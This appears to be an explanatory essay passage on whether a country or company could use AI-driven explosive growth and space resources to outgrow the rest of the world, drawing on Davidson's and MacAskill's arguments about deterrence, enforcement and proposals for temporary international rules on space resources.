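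Davidson sets out his case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. He expects AI that can do all human work, mental and physical, to change this. A country could then turn its output into more labor, which produces more output, so larger economies would grow faster:

output = starting output / (1 − k × starting output × time)

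Here k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's output and grows at 5% a year at first, while the follower grows at 2.5%. The leader's output is three times the follower's after 10 years, 11 times after 18 years, and about 100 times after 19.8 years. The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so something has to slow the growth before then.

Because the other countries could trade with one another and grow as one large economy, a country can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about 25%. Davidson notes that Britain's position improved eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73%.

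Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle. Followers can hire away experts, steal designs and take apart the robots they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build the new machines. The US government would have to block these sales and accept slower growth for a while. Davidson thinks a group of allies might do this to outgrow authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power might do it for its own benefit. He is unsure whether it would work.

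A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to stop once AI has replaced the people who know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. These lead times are roughly consistent with a simple calculation. A country with 1% of world output would need to gain 6.6 doublings on the others to equal them, which takes a lead of nearly seven years with yearly doubling or seven months with monthly doubling.

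The Earth has room for such a lead. Energy use could double about 13 times before it equaled all the sunlight that reaches the planet, though heat would become a problem sooner. If people used energy equal to 1% of that sunlight, about 95 times today's consumption, and got it from nuclear power or from orbit, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. An economy that kept growing beyond that point would have a strong reason to move its industry into space.

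Davidson argues that space would mostly make an existing lead permanent. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system's resources, which would leave its share unchanged. But a country that had reached 90% through better technology would normally lose its lead once progress slowed and others caught up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system before then, it would keep its lead. The United States or China would gain much more if the first to arrive could take everything, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

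Davidson applies the same reasoning to companies. A company that owned $1 trillion worth of factories and robots would need about nine doublings to pass the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. If it had nine months before a competitor matched its AI, its machines would have to double every month. He thinks this is unlikely right after AI first matches human workers, when he expects a doubling to take about a year, but more plausible after a further burst of AI progress.

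### Whether an actor must dominate the Earth before it can hold orbit

Both routes face the objection that orbital supremacy would result from dominance on Earth and could not cause it. An actor that could protect its launch sites from bombing and low orbit from a nuclear burst would already have the advantage on the ground.

This objection is close to decisive against the military route. Shooting down another country's rockets is an act of war, and the victim would have strong reason to strike the attacker's launch sites in return. The main exception would be an actor whose industry in space no longer needed supplies from Earth, because it could keep fighting after losing its launch sites. But it would first need years of undisturbed growth.

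The objection is weaker against the growth route, because the nuclear deterrence that protects China from American coercion also protects American launch sites from Chinese attack. China could not bomb a launch site to slow down a mining project without risking a nuclear war. A nuclear-armed state could therefore build a large industry in space without dominating anyone, as long as its rivals did not consider that industry worse than war.

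An actor would still have to turn its wealth into power at some point. On the CBO figures given earlier, the United States would pay about 172 times as much for interceptors as a rival pays for the missiles they engage. An actor 172 times as rich as its rival could afford this. Getting that rich would take a lead of 7.4 doublings, or about seven and a half months if its economy doubled every month. Interceptors would not stop a bomb that arrived by truck or ship, but an actor that rich could also spend heavily on finding such bombs.

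The rival would probably see this coming. A nuclear-armed government that expected to be defenseless within a year would have more leverage now than later, and might threaten war to stop the project or to get a share of it. The most dangerous time on the growth route may therefore come before the leader is strong enough to be safe.

### The case for early rules on space resources

MacAskill wants countries to agree on rules before anyone reaches that point, for two reasons. A country or company could use resources from the solar system to turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority without fighting. And nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

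The rules could ban owning or using certain resources, limit how much can be owned or used, or require many countries to approve each claim. They could also be looser, like the Artemis Accords, a set of nonbinding US-led agreements on space. MacAskill would make the rules temporary, because nobody yet knows the best way to share out space. Some could take effect only if AI progress began to accelerate sharply or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

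The 1% trigger would work well if the space economy grew slowly, but badly if it grew fast. If the Earth's economy stayed about the same size, a space economy that doubled every month would equal it only seven months after the trigger. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, as an example of a successful temporary agreement. It began under interim terms, and the permanent ones took effect nine years later.

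Governments may find it easier to accept limits while they don't know who will lead. According to McKenna, Deudney thinks the Outer Space Treaty banned national claims because in 1967 neither superpower was sure that it would reach the Moon first, so both gave up their claims rather than risk coming second. MacAskill thinks a similar bargain could appeal to the country leading in AI, since a guaranteed 80% of very large gains is much better than an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of nothing.

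There is currently little sign of such a bargain. MacAskill says that governments do not take the subject seriously because they think very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. He also says that the United States is very permissive toward private mining. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, by the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), argues that the institutions built during the Cold War to govern space no longer do their job. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* considers early work on the subject potentially valuable, but finds the path to making a difference less clear than in some of the other areas the organization recommends.

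The hardest part of a promise to share the solar system would be enforcing it. A country might keep the promise while others could still hurt it, then break the promise after outgrowing them. The other countries would need something that kept its value as the leader grew, such as their own mines and power stations in space, or inspectors with access to the leader's factories from the start.
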